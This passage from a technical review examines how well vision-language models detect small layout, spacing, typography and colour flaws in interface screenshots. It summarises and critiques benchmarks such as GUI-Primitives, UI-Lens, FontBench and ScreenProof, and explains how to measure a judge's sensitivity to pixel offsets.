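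Kim and colleagues also tried to make comparison easier by giving GPT-5-main an extra image in which brighter areas marked larger pixel differences. Its accuracy on spatial questions rose from 50.1% to 55.4%, but its average over all ten kinds of difference did not improve. Joining the two pictures side by side in one image lowered the average from 71.3% to 68.2%. Using a single image therefore does not automatically make comparison easier, which is weak evidence against the hope that reference-free judges do better than DiffSpot's recall implies.

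*Beyond Pixel Diffs* is about visual regression testing, in which developers compare each new version of a page with an approved screenshot to catch accidental changes. Zhang, Le and colleagues built 9,906 pairs of web screenshots, each with one change, and asked models to describe it. Unlike in DiffSpot, small shifts, minor spacing adjustments, subtle alignment changes and slight changes of colour or font size count as noise, and the correct answer for those pairs is "no change". Removing a button or rearranging a grid counts as a real change.

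The study covered only two general-purpose vision-language models, both small and several generations old. Qwen2-VL-7B reported a change in 66% of the pairs with a real one and correctly dismissed 99.6% of the noise. Llama-3.2-11B reported 79% of the real changes but dismissed only 22% of the noise. DiffSpot shows the same trade-off between detecting real changes and dismissing noise. Qwen's score on noise is hard to interpret, however, because a model that cannot detect a 4 px shift scores the same as one that detects it and classifies it as unimportant.

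The researchers trained captioning models on these labeled pairs, and the models dismissed between 86% and 97% of the noise while still reporting more than 93% of the real changes. That is useful when developers want fewer alerts, but anyone who reused such a model to judge the row of cards would be using a model trained to ignore the error.

### Drawing a sensitivity curve

A sensitivity curve plots the share of flaws a judge detects against flaw size, for one CSS property at a time, whereas a single recall figure mixes sizes and properties. DiffSpot's easy, medium and hard levels amount to a curve with three points.

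Kim and colleagues measured a finer curve for GPT-4o, with 100 pairs of drawn shapes at each setting and four answers to choose from. When one shape's brightness changed by 5%, the model did about as well as chance. Its accuracy passed 70% only when the change reached roughly 25%. GPT-4o is an old model, so the numbers matter less than the method. When a shape moved, the model responded more to the distance relative to the shape's size than to the distance in pixels. When a shape vanished, accuracy was nearly perfect with four or fewer shapes on the canvas and fell below 60% with more than 32. Tests that measure a curve for web pages should therefore keep the size and number of elements constant, or at least record them.

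For the position of the third card, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Collect 200 clean pages, each with a row of matching elements.
2. Make copies of every page in which one element is off by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 px, half to the left and half to the right. Using the same pages at every size ensures that the curve reflects the flaw and not a change of pages.
3. Read the bounding boxes after rendering to confirm that the element moved by the intended distance and that nothing else moved. This replaces DiffSpot's third condition, which causes trouble for visible edges.
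4. Show the copies and the clean pages to the judge in random order, in the format it will have in use. A reference-free judge gets one screenshot at a time.
5. Count a detection only when the judge names the right element and the right kind of fault. Apply the same rule to the clean pages, and call the resulting rate f.
6. Correct the detection rate d at each size for lucky hits: corrected rate = (d − f) / (1 − f).

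The correction assumes that the judge would raise the same false alarms with or without the flaw. The following example uses invented figures for a judge that flags the element on 10% of the clean pages.

| Offset | Judge flags the element | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 px (clean) | 10% | 0% |
| 1 px | 12% | 2% |
| 2 px | 19% | 10% |
| 4 px | 37% | 30% |
| 8 px | 64% | 60% |
| 16 px | 91% | 90% |

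The corrected rate passes 50% at about 6.7 px, two-thirds of the way from 4 to 8 px, and this threshold is a convenient way to compare judges. With 200 pages, the 37% rate at 4 px has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a second judge that flagged 40% would not be clearly better.

A judge that only gives scores counts as detecting a flaw when it scores the flawed copy lower than the clean original. If its score for the same screenshot varies between 7 and 8, it will appear to detect flaws of any size. The control is to score the clean page twice and count how often the second score is lower than the first.

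Testers should record each offset both in CSS pixels and in pixels of the screenshot after the provider's software has resized it. If the software halves the screenshot's width and height, a threshold of 6.7 px on the page corresponds to about 3.3 px in the image the model receives. If the threshold on the page falls to about 3.3 px when the test is repeated at full size, shrinking accounts for the loss of sensitivity. If it stays near 6.7 px, sending larger screenshots will not help.

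## Misalignment, uneven spacing and overlap

To plot how often a judge detects an offset, a tester needs an exact rule for when an element is out of place. Such rules can be defined using bounding boxes, although good designs sometimes break each of them. Researchers have tested models on spatial relations in interfaces, but mostly with tasks where a 4 px difference would not change the answer.

### Exact definitions

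A bounding box has a left edge x, a top edge y, a width w and a height h, so its right edge is at x + w and its bottom edge at y + h. For two elements, 1 and 2:

- Alignment means sharing an edge or a centre line. The elements are left-aligned if x₁ = x₂, right-aligned if x₁ + w₁ = x₂ + w₂, and centred on each other if x₁ + w₁/2 = x₂ + w₂/2. The same formulas with y and h cover tops, bottoms and middles.
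- The gap between element 1 and its right-hand neighbour is x₂ − (x₁ + w₁). A row is evenly spaced if all its gaps are equal.
- Containment means that no edge of the inner element lies outside the outer one. If an edge does, the content overflows, and the distance by which it sticks out is the size of the overflow.
- Overlap means that the boxes share some area. Horizontally, they share the smaller of the two right edges minus the larger of the two left edges, and both this number and its vertical counterpart must be positive.
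- Occlusion is overlap in which the browser paints one element on top and hides part of the other.

The three cards are aligned along their top edges, but the gaps between them are 24 and 28 px. If their 936 px container runs from x = 24 to x = 960, the third card, which ends at 668 + 296 = 964, also overflows it by 4 px and is out of line with anything else that ends at 960. One wrong margin then causes uneven spacing, overflow and misalignment, and a fair grader would accept any of the three as a description of the flaw.

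Applying the formulas takes some human judgment. Two elements of different widths can share a left edge or a right edge but not both, so the tester has to know which line the designer meant to align them on. Browsers can place elements at fractions of a pixel, so a test for equality needs a small tolerance, such as 0.5 px. A label inside a button overlaps the button completely, so overlap suggests an error only when neither element is meant to contain the other.

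### Good designs that break the rules

Geometric alignment lines up elements' bounding boxes, while optical alignment lines up their visual centres. In a play button, for example, a right-pointing triangle 24 px wide sits inside a circle. The centre of the triangle's bounding box is 12 px from its left edge, but its centre of mass is only 8 px from that edge. The triangle therefore looks too far left when its box is centred in the circle, so designers often move it to the right. Moving it 4 px puts its centre of mass at the circle's centre, so the button looks better with the same offset that makes the row of cards look worse.

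Some overlap is intentional, such as a red badge with the number of unread messages on the corner of a bell icon. The annotation rules and prompts in the supplement to *UI-Lens* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of display faults in phone apps, therefore exclude overlap caused by pop-ups and by viewers' comments that scroll across a video. They also exclude clipping at the edge of a scrollable list, where a half-visible row shows that there is more below.

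Uneven gaps can be deliberate too. In a form, a label might sit 8 px above its own field and 24 px below the previous one, so that users can tell which field it belongs to. Setting every gap to 16 px would make the form harder to read. The equal-gap rule therefore applies only to gaps with the same role, and a judge working from a screenshot has to infer the roles before comparing the distances.

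### Minimal pairs in GUI-Primitives

*GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, August 2026) tests whether models can find an element from its position relative to another one. The benchmark contains 994 instructions for clicking on a screenshot, in 497 pairs. Both instructions in a pair use the same screenshot and the same reference element, or anchor, but a different relation. For example, one asks for the element above the "replace" button and the other asks for the element below it. In about half the pairs, the rest of the wording also varies slightly. A model that always clicks the most eye-catching element gets at most one instruction in each pair right.

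The benchmark covers seven relations, with 142 instructions each. It uses real desktop screenshots for 290 of the instructions and program-drawn screens for the other 704. All the containment and occlusion screens are program-drawn, because datasets of real screenshots rarely record which panel holds an element or what covers it.

Jahin and Parvez tested 19 models, seven commercial and 12 openly downloadable. Each model had to reply with the coordinates of a click, which counted as correct if it fell inside the target's bounding box. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 31.3%, followed by GPT-5 with 26.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a far smaller open model, reached 22.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached only 7.3%. People chose the right element 96.9% of the time on a checked subset, but they had the easier task of choosing between two marked boxes.

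The table pools results from all 19 models. "Other candidate" is the correct element for the twin instruction. The last column includes only clicks that hit one of the two candidates.

| Relation | Hit target | Hit other candidate | Hit neither | Share of candidate hits on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (same row or column) | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% | 73% |
| Proximity (nearest or farthest) | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 89% |
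| Containment (inside or outside) | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% | 55% |
| Occlusion (visible or partly hidden) | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% | 55% |
| Left or right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 90% |
| Above or below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 90% |
| Position in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 82% |

Most clicks hit neither candidate, so the low accuracy is weak evidence about whether models understand words such as "nearest". When a click hit one of the two, it was usually the correct one for proximity, direction and list position. For containment and occlusion, the choices were statistically indistinguishable from chance, though only on drawn screens. The alignment result is unsettled because the share of correct choices falls from 73% to 53% if clicks within one box diagonal of a candidate's centre also count as choosing it.

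The same pattern is sharper in the strongest models. On 185 human-checked instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 clicked one of the candidates only 62 times, but 60 of those clicks were on the target.

Small targets explain part of the difficulty. On the real screenshots, 96% of clicks hit neither candidate, and the median target covered 0.05% of the image, or a square about 32 px wide on a 1,920 × 1,080 px screen. Jahin and Parvez also shrank large screenshots to at most 1,500 px on the long edge before sending them to the commercial models, to keep the coordinates consistent.

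### Clicks that stop at the anchor

Some wrong clicks land on the anchor, the element that the instruction names. Asked for the element above "replace", Claude Opus 4.7 clicked "replace". Jahin and Parvez call this anchor-collapse, and count it whenever a click misses the target but falls within one diagonal of the anchor's box. They interpret it as the model finding the anchor but not moving on to its neighbour. In a related failure, the model gives nearly the same click for both instructions in a pair, as if the relation made no difference.

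Anchor-collapse accounts for 28% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's, so it is common but does not explain most errors. The definition may inflate the count. A 32 px toolbar icon has a diagonal of about 45 px, and the centre of the next icon may be only 40 px away. A click that narrowly misses the correct neighbour could then count as a collapse onto the anchor.

Jahin and Parvez also tested whether models could choose the right element without having to locate it, by drawing numbered marks on the two candidates and asking for a number. GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%, which suggests that it understood most of the relations but had trouble locating the elements or giving their coordinates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 22% to 57%, and OS-Atlas-Base-7B, a model trained for interfaces, rose from 10% to 52%. Both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two marks.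 Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 40%, which is worse than guessing and hard to reconcile with its 60 correct choices out of 62. Perhaps many of its replies did not name a valid mark.

A judge that draws boxes around faults could make a similar error. It might detect that the row of cards is uneven but box the second card, which it used as the reference, instead of the third. That would count as a miss even though the judge detected the flaw.

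### Overflow and overlap in commercial apps

UI-Lens asks models to find faults, not to follow directions to an element. Xiang and colleagues collected 4,759 pages from 11 Chinese apps, and design experts annotated them. Five of the six defect categories concern a single screen:

- Text overflow: text, or a unit that includes text, extends past the edge of its visible container.
- Cropped content: an element or piece of text is cut off.
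- Container overlap: elements cover each other by mistake.
- Undisplayed content: an area that should have content is blank.
- Abnormal text ellipsis: three dots replace text that should be complete, as on a button.

The sixth, text inconsistency, covers contradictions between screens, such as a price that changes on the way to the checkout.

Well-made apps contain few display faults, so the experts made more by hand in Figma, a design tool. To fake a bad ellipsis, a designer covers the end of a text with a rectangle in the background colour, then adds three dots in a matching font. The edit changes only the picture, not the code, so no browser record confirms its size. According to a third-party summary of *UI-Lens* on the website Paper Notes, there are 1,030 such examples, and the models' average accuracy was 62.8% on the handmade faults and 61.8% on the real ones. The handmade faults therefore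 do not seem to have been unusually easy or hard.

Published figures for the benchmark differ slightly. The *Dataset Card for UI-Lens* lists 4,566 pages in the released Chinese set. The paper's abstract mentions ten models and reports average F1 scores of 20.4% for text overflow, 31.2% for container overlap and 10.6% for text inconsistency. The supplement lists nine models, and the Paper Notes summary reports nine-model averages of 22.2%, 33.8% and 11.4% for the same categories. Omitting one model that scored about 4% on text overflow would explain the difference in that category.

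The scores by model come from the same summary, with F1 in per cent.

| Category | Pages | Average of models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seed1.6-Vision | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text overflow | 716 | 22.2 | 64.7 | 52.5 | 6.8 |
| Cropped content | 790 | 42.1 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 25.5 |
| Container overlap | 872 | 33.8 | 65.1 | 63.2 | 34.7 |
| Undisplayed content | 850 | 57.8 | 67.7 | 69.3 | 60.2 |
| Abnormal text ellipsis | 928 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 77.3 | 81.1 |
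| Text inconsistency | 603 | 11.4 | 24.9 | 7.6 | 19.4 |

In each single-screen category, half the pages have the defect, so flagging every page would again give an F1 of about 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores just below that on overflow, cropping and overlap. GPT-5, by contrast, scores 6.8% on overflow. If at least half of its flags were right, it found only about 4% of the overflows, or 13 of 358. Average accuracy was 50.0% on text overflow and 54.1% on container overlap, compared with 50% for random guessing.

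Much of the variation in F1 reflects how readily a model flags a page as faulty. Across categories, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 81.4% and a precision of 56.9%. With equal numbers of faulty and sound pages, that implies a false-alarm rate of about 62%. Seed1.5-VL, made by ByteDance, had a recall of 27.1% and a precision of 75.7%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 9%. Recall exceeds the false-alarm rate by roughly 20 points for Gemini and 18 for Seed1.5-VL, so the two models distinguished faulty pages from sound ones about equally well. These figures are rough because the published rates are averages over several categories.

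GPT-5 scored 81% on ellipses but only 7% on overflow, which suggests that small size alone does not explain its errors, since three dots on a button are small too. A model can read an ellipsis as a symbol, but to find an overflow it has to compare the position of the letters with that of the border around them. The overflows may also have been fainter than the dots, and the published scores cannot rule this out.

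UI-Lens has no category for misalignment or uneven gaps. The closest match is an instruction in the prompt for undisplayed content to report an element whose left and right padding differ by more than 8 px. The 4 px error in the row of cards would fall below that threshold. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Naming the fault before repairing it

DesignBench, by Xiao and colleagues (June 2025), includes alignment issues. Nine models had to repair its 111 faulty pages and identify the types of issue they saw from a list of six. Their average accuracy at identifying issues was 27.1%. GPT-4o did best at 39.5%, while Llama-3.2-11B reached only 1.5%.

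Even the best score, GPT-4o's 39.5%, is poor for this collection. The published shares of the issue types are consistent with 166 labels in total, 70 of them for alignment. If no page has that label twice, 70 of the 111 pages, or 63%, have an alignment issue. A program that always answered "alignment" would be at least partly right on those pages. The 63% is only roughly comparable with GPT-4o's score, because the scores seem to include partial credit for pages with several issues.

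The models received the source code along with the screenshot, so their low scores do not measure visual ability alone. Average accuracy was 34% on pages in plain HTML and CSS but 22% on pages written with Vue, a library for building interfaces. This gap suggests that the models relied partly on the code to diagnose the faults, although the pages also differ between the two groups. Every page in the task had a fault, so the results do not show how often the models would report a fault on a page that had none.

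### Pointing at an element and noticing a 4 px offset

GUI-Primitives tests pointing, which tolerates much larger errors than 4 px. A click on a 296 px wide card can be almost 148 px to either side of the centre and still count as correct. The alignment questions ask which element is in the same row or column as the anchor, and the third card is in the same row whether it starts at x = 664 or 668. The proximity questions contrast the nearest element with the farthest, and the difference between those distances is usually much larger than 4 px. The error could affect a question that compared the second card's two neighbours, because the first card is 24 px away and the third is 28 px away.

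A blurring experiment supports the distinction. Jahin and Parvez blurred the screenshots with a standard deviation of 12 px, which smears each sharp edge over dozens of pixels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell only from 22.0% to 16.7%, while its accuracy on a blank image was 6.5%. Most of its correct clicks therefore did not depend on fine detail, whereas a 4 px offset would be very hard to see in the blurred screenshots. This result comes from one small model whose accuracy was already low, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

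The two abilities probably share a component, since both require the model to represent where elements are. A model that cannot place an element to within 50 px when asked for its coordinates seems unlikely to compare two gaps to within 4 px. It might still detect the unevenness as a visual pattern, much as a person can see that a picture hangs crooked without knowing the angle. GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87% with marked candidates, which shows that a model can judge correctly but click in the wrong place.

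UI-Lens and DesignBench come closer to testing whether a model notices layout faults, because the model has to find the fault itself, but neither provides a series of offsets of known size. DiffSpot varies the size of its changes, with position among the easier properties, but it gives the model a correct version for comparison. A direct test would use the same pages for pointing and noticing. It would ask a model to click the third card, then ask in a separate session whether any card is out of place, and repeat this at offsets from 1 to 16 px. If click accuracy stays level while detection rises with the offset, a good pointing score would not be evidence that a model used as a judge can see a 4 px error.

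## Small text and subtle colour differences

A model judging a page can read every label correctly and still miss that one is in 14 px type while the others are in 16 px. It can recognise the letters without registering the text's typeface, size, weight (stroke thickness), letter spacing or line height. Similarly, it can correctly call two buttons blue and miss that they are different blues.

### How small text can get before models misread it

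Models can read very small type. *Hawkeye* (2026) measured how small clean digital text can get before models misread it. Most commercial models read at least 90% of characters correctly at heights down to about 5 px, though GPT-4o needed 7.2 px. At 4 px, GPT-6 Astra read only 27% correctly. In photographs, accuracy began to fall at around 20 px.

Few people would be comfortable reading 5 px text on a web page, so a model's correct transcription is poor evidence that the text is large enough for users. The model may also miss text that users could read, because these limits apply to the image it receives, and software may shrink a long page until 12 px type is only 4 px.

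Models often recognise when text has become too small. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) tested seven models on printed codes at less than half the size each model needed. None read a single code correctly, and they rarely claimed to have done so. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol confidently answered that the code was unreadable 98% of the time. This result may not carry over to ordinary words, which are easier to guess from context. A blurred label beside a magnifying glass, for example, is probably "Search". In *Hawkeye*'s tests, a small open model inserted 1.83 extra words for every real one before the additional training, and 0.80 after it.

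### FontBench

Benson (2026), in *FontBench*, tested whether models can see how text is set. Each model gets a cropped image of text on a white background and has to identify six attributes:

- the typeface, from 50 that are popular on the web
- its category, such as serif or handwriting
- the weight: thin, regular, bold or black
- any modifier, such as italic or underline
- the letter spacing: tight, normal or loose
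- the line height: tight, normal or loose

An exact match requires all six to be right. Benson has since extended the comparison to 17 model configurations, each scored on the same 728 images. Results for seven of the configurations appear below, in per cent.

| Model | Exact match | Typeface | Category | Weight | Modifier | Letter spacing | Line height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.1 | 45.1 | 96.8 | 91.5 | 99.3 | 94.6 | 99.3 |
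| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.9 | 65.1 | 97.3 | 90.5 | 99.7 | 82.8 | 70.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3 | 42.9 | 96.4 | 82.1 | 99.6 | 80.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 12.2 | 19.2 | 94.5 | 87.5 | 98.9 | 79.8 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.0 | 14.7 | 83.4 | 77.5 | 97.7 | 55.5 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.2 | 12.5 | 85.0 | 75.3 | 97.7 | 61.5 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 62.1 | 71.3 | 83.7 | 42.9 | 42.2 |

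The models most often get the name of the typeface wrong. When that attribute is excluded, Astra's exact-match score rises from 40.1% to 83.2%. Judging a web page seldom requires knowing the typeface's name, so the low overall scores overstate the problem for layout. Spacing matters more, and the models differ widely on it.

The text is 22 px high, so tight letter spacing removes 1.1 px per letter and loose spacing adds 2.6 px. The three line heights are 25.3, 31.9 and 41.8 px. Claude Fable 5.1 classified letter spacing correctly 80.6% of the time but line height only 40.0% of the time, even though neighbouring line heights differ by at least 6.6 px. The model may detect these differences but apply a different definition of "normal" from the test's. A judge comparing two paragraphs on the same page would not need that definition to see that they differ.

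Astra scored 99.3% on line height in FontBench, far above the median of 4.0% that Zhang and colleagues found in DiffSpot. DiffSpot's largest change was 0.20 em, while FontBench's options are 0.30 and 0.45 em apart, and Astra is newer than any model tested in DiffSpot. The two results are compatible if models can identify a clearly loose paragraph but miss a slight change.

FontBench is one author's test, and Benson has not measured how well people do on it. The comparison uses 728 of the 1,824 images, many of which repeat the same sentence or use closely related fonts. The ranking also changed quickly. When Benson announced the benchmark on 9 September, Astra was "miles ahead" of its nearest competitor, but later that month Claude Opus 5.5 came within about a point of Astra.

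### A conflicting result on bold and italic

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe another benchmark of the same name in *Reading ≠ Seeing*. They asked 15 models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about 250 images of text, with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. Thirteen of the models identified the text's colour at least 89% of the time. The best score was 80.8% for typeface, 52.4% for size and 33.6% for style (regular, bold, italic or bold italic). Models answered "regular" for 67% to 80% of the images.

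Benson's results are far better on similar attributes. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 got 83.7% of the modifiers right, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 28.0% on style in the test by Zhou and colleagues. The mix of images could explain part of the gap. If most of Benson's samples have no modifier, a model that always answers "regular" would score well on them but badly on a balanced set. The gap may also exist because some images that Zhou and colleagues labelled bold looked regular, which can happen when a font has no bold version.

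Zhou and colleagues gave three models further training on 3,000 examples. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on size rose from 44.4% to 66.4%, but scores on style rose by at most 1.6 points. They conclude that current vision encoders cannot compare the thickness of a stroke with what is normal for the typeface. However, mislabelled images would also keep style scores from improving, and Benson's weight scores rise from 71.3% for Haiku to 91.5% for Astra, which suggests that some models do see stroke thickness. The size result is more convincing, because the gain from training shows that the image vectors already contained the information and the model had not learned to use it.

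When Zhou and colleagues shrank the images to a quarter of their original size, the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on size questions fell to chance. Even a model that measures well would probably make some of these errors, because 24-point text in the shrunken image looks like 6-point text in the original. Similarly, a model judging screenshots cannot tell 16 px type at half size from 8 px type at full size unless the prompt gives the scale, although it can still compare the sizes of labels within a screenshot.

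### Colour difference as a distance

Colour scientists express the difference between two colours as a distance, called Delta E or ΔE. They first convert each colour to CIELAB, a set of three coordinates that the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) defined in 1976. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The other two give the colour's position between green and red (a*) and between blue and yellow (b*). The simplest Delta E is the straight-line distance:

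ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

Suppose each of the three cards has a button, and the first two buttons are blue, rgb(37, 99, 235), which is about (46.1, 31.0, −73.8) in CIELAB. The table gives two possible colours for the third button and the distance of each from that blue.

| Third button | L*, a*, b* | Straight-line ΔE | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rgb(29, 78, 216) | 39.0, 36.8, −74.6 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
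| rgb(40, 102, 235) | 46.9, 29.3, −72.4 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

For the darker button, the calculation is √(7.1² + 5.8² + 0.8²) = 9.2. The last column uses a newer formula, CIEDE2000, which is the current CIE standard. Equal distances in CIELAB do not look equally large across all colours, which led to a series of corrections (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026, *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*). CIEDE2000 reduces the distance between saturated blues like these.

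Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* that a Delta E of about 1 is often considered just noticeable under controlled viewing. The button at 7.1 should therefore be easy to spot, while the one at 1.0 is near the limit of what people can see. The 1.0 difference would be even harder to see on the page, because the buttons are on separate cards and do not touch.

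### Tests of colour discrimination

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models that newer ones have since replaced. On questions about comparing colours in an image, the best model, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, scored 71.3%, against 79.8% for people. When the models had to choose the numerical code for the colour of a plain image, the best score was 63.5%. An earlier test, *VLM's Eye Examination* (2024), found that two LLaVA models were less sensitive to green than to other colours.

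The October 2026 test by Yue and colleagues includes more recent models and calculates every answer from the colour formulas, so it does not depend on human labels. In one task, the model sees three patches, A, B and C, and decides whether B or C differs more from A. One difference is always at least 4 units larger than the other. GPT-5.4 was right on 22 of 24 sets, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 21 each, and the four Qwen3-VL models on 18 or 19. Guessing would average 12. Yue and colleagues describe the Qwen scores as a plateau specific to that family, but a gap of three or four sets out of 24 is too small to establish a difference between models.

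Another of their tasks is closer to reference-free judging. The model sees one patch of a standard skin colour that has been shifted by a Delta E of about 4, 8 or 14, and has to name the direction of the shift without seeing the original. An answer counts as correct if it is within one step of the true direction on a wheel of eight. GPT-5.4 scored 79% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56%, compared with 37.5% for guessing. Neither task shows whether a model could detect a Delta E close to 1. Yue and colleagues also have no human scores for comparison.

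GPT-4o's results on the brightness test by Kim and colleagues can be roughly converted to the same scale. If their percentages refer to the range of screen values, then for a mid-grey shape, the 5% change that left GPT-4o guessing is a CIEDE2000 difference of roughly 5, and the 25% change it needed is roughly 20. GPT-4o would then have been guessing at differences several times larger than people need to see a change. On questions about object attributes, including colour, size and defects, GPT-4o scored 51.5%, the newer GPT-5-thinking 83.6% and people 92.0%.

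Some of the loss might occur in the vision encoder. Ehab and colleagues tested more than 50 encoders on 18 reference colours. For each reference, they sampled 500 nearby colours, including 250 that people cannot tell from it, and checked whether those were also the 250 that the encoder placed closest to the reference. The best overlap (IoU) was about 0.22, which they interpret as weak agreement with human vision. But choosing 250 of the 500 at random would give about 0.33. A best score below that is hard to explain from the published method, so the result is weak evidence about what a judge can see.

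### Correct words and shared colour names

A judge that describes the page before scoring it might write "three cards, each with a blue button labelled Choose plan". That description fits the clean page, and it still fits if the third button is the darker blue or its label is 2 px smaller, so a score based on the description would not change.

When models try to identify a font, what the text says can override how it looks. *Texture or Semantics?* (2025) tested 13 models on images that included the name of one font written in another, and the models tended to answer with the name they read. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test, every Qwen model fell to 6.7% on these images, the same as guessing among 15 fonts. Step-by-step prompts and worked examples made no significant difference in the original study. Naming a font is an unusual request, and a model checking for oversized or undersized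 labels may behave differently, but correct text could plausibly distract it in the same way.

Colour names discard even more, because there are few of them. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that five small open models each used only four to six names consistently around the colour wheel. Models can also choose the wrong name. When Yue and colleagues asked for one of 11 basic colour names, models matched the reference on only two or three of eight chart patches in standard daylight. Some of these errors may be borderline cases, because the patches were less distinct than the text colours that Zhou and colleagues used, and a formula assigned the reference names.

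Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that asking a model to describe differences before answering can make it miss them. When GPT-5-main had to describe the differences between two pictures first, its accuracy on attributes fell from 72.9% to 70.8%, often because it wrote that there was no difference. Its accuracy rose to 76.5% when it reasoned and answered in a single step. The drop is small, and the pictures were not interfaces.

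Models can also describe an image correctly and still misjudge it. Yue and colleagues showed models pairs of colour charts in which one had a colour cast. Claude Opus 4.7 named the cast correctly in all 24 pairs, but in eight of them it chose the wrong chart as the properly balanced one.

### Where evidence on interfaces is missing

DiffSpot changes type and colour on web pages, but it measures colour in steps on a CSS scale, so its results do not show how detection varies with Delta E. The other colour tests use charts, patches, photographs and drawn shapes, and FontBench uses text on plain white. The closest test of typography in real layouts is *A Typography Benchmark for Co-Creative Graphic-Design Agents*, which draws on 989 design templates. None of the four models tested identified more than 29.9% of the fonts, and none exactly recovered any separately styled stretch of text. However,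 the templates are for posters and similar designs, not app screens, and exact recovery is a stricter test than noticing that a label looks wrong.

It is unclear whether a real page would make these flaws easier or harder to detect. Matching buttons and labels give the judge something to compare with, which FontBench's isolated samples lack. But a page also has far more to look at, and the wrong colour may appear only in a thin accent, as in ScreenProof, whereas a test patch is one solid colour. Kim and colleagues varied both the size and brightness of the changed shape, and for GPT-4o the amount of brightness change mattered more than size. It is unknown whether that holds for a 2 px underline on a crowded page.

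## Finding flaws without a reference, and false alarms

A judge comparing two screenshots only has to find a difference between them, but a judge given a single screenshot has to infer from the page how it should look. It can miss a real flaw or report one on a clean page. ScreenProof measures both errors. Each of the five commercial models tested on it missed more than half of the flaws, and they flagged between 18% and 82% of the clean pages.

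### The page as its own standard

A judge without a reference can find the error in the row of cards only by recognising that the three cards are siblings, measuring both gaps, noticing that 24 px and 28 px differ, and deciding that the designer did not intend the difference. Even then, the page does not show which gap is wrong, because there is only one of each size. A fourth card with another 24 px gap would show that the 28 px gap is the error. If the judge had a correct version to compare with the page, it would not need to group the cards or guess what the designer intended.

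Khan and colleagues found that a reference helps judges find flaws in generated pictures. Judges missed about half of the flawed pictures when they scored them alone with no criteria, but gave a perfect score to only 22% to 30% when they also saw the original. These two measures are not quite comparable, because a judge can lower a score without noticing the flaw. Using a different correct picture as the reference worked even better. Perfect scores for flawed pictures fell from 22% to 16% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 28% to 17% with Qwen3.5, so the benefit does not depend on matching the two pictures pixel by pixel.

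*OddGridBench* (Weng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the comparison between siblings on its own. Each grid had five to nine rows and columns of identical icons, except for one that differed slightly in colour, size, rotation or position. People located 87% of the odd icons. The best of 19 models, Qwen3-VL-32B, located 68%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 49% and GPT-5 29%. Shifts in position were among the hardest differences to find. The odd icon was moved by 5% to 12% of its cell in each direction, roughly 3 to 10 px, which is close to the size of the error in the row of cards. People found 78% of these shifts, Qwen3-VL-32B 39%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.5% and GPT-5 5%.

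Some of these errors came from naming the wrong cell, since Gemini's overall score rose from 49% to 61% when Weng and colleagues accepted near misses. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Every grid also contained an odd icon, so the test does not measure false alarms.

*Spotting Setting-Related UI Display Bugs in Android Apps*, a 2026 study, gives an idea of how common false alarms can be on real screens. It tested GPT-4o on single screenshots taken after a change of system settings, such as dark mode or larger text. Of GPT-4o's 273 bug reports, 249 were wrong. In one, the model attributed an empty area to dark mode, but the app had no events to show. The study explains the errors by the lack of a screenshot from before the change. That is plausible, but the study defines a bug as something the new setting caused, which a single screenshot often cannot establish, and GPT-4o is an old model.

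False alarms can be rare when a model compares two identical screenshots. In DiffSpot, by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each reported a difference on less than 2% of the unchanged pairs. But this task is much simpler than checking a single clean page, because the model does not have to decide whether anything looks wrong.

### How ScreenProof makes its faults

Sun and colleagues started with phone screens that a model wrote as HTML in eight design languages, which are phone makers' rules for shapes, colours, icons and controls. They kept a screen only if two judge models found that it followed the published rules, and 80% of the 223 screens passed. Their software then changed an element in the code, rendered the page again and read the element's bounding box from the DOM. They discarded copies in which the change was not visible on the first screen.

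The main test has 2,765 screenshots, of which 2,158 have one fault each and 607 are clean. The clean ones include 120 real screens, mostly from phone makers' websites, and 487 generated ones.

- General faults (920) look wrong in any design. They include missing images, overlaps, overflowing text, low contrast and buttons too small to tap.
- Local style faults (576) give one element a different corner radius, accent colour, surface material or icon from its siblings. On one page, a button's corner radius drops from 28 to 9 px while the cards keep 28 px.
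- Transplanted components (662) come from another design system, such as an iOS tab bar on a page in the style of OPPO's ColorOS.

None of these faults involves slight misalignment or uneven spacing between elements, so the test's results can only suggest how a judge would handle the row of cards.

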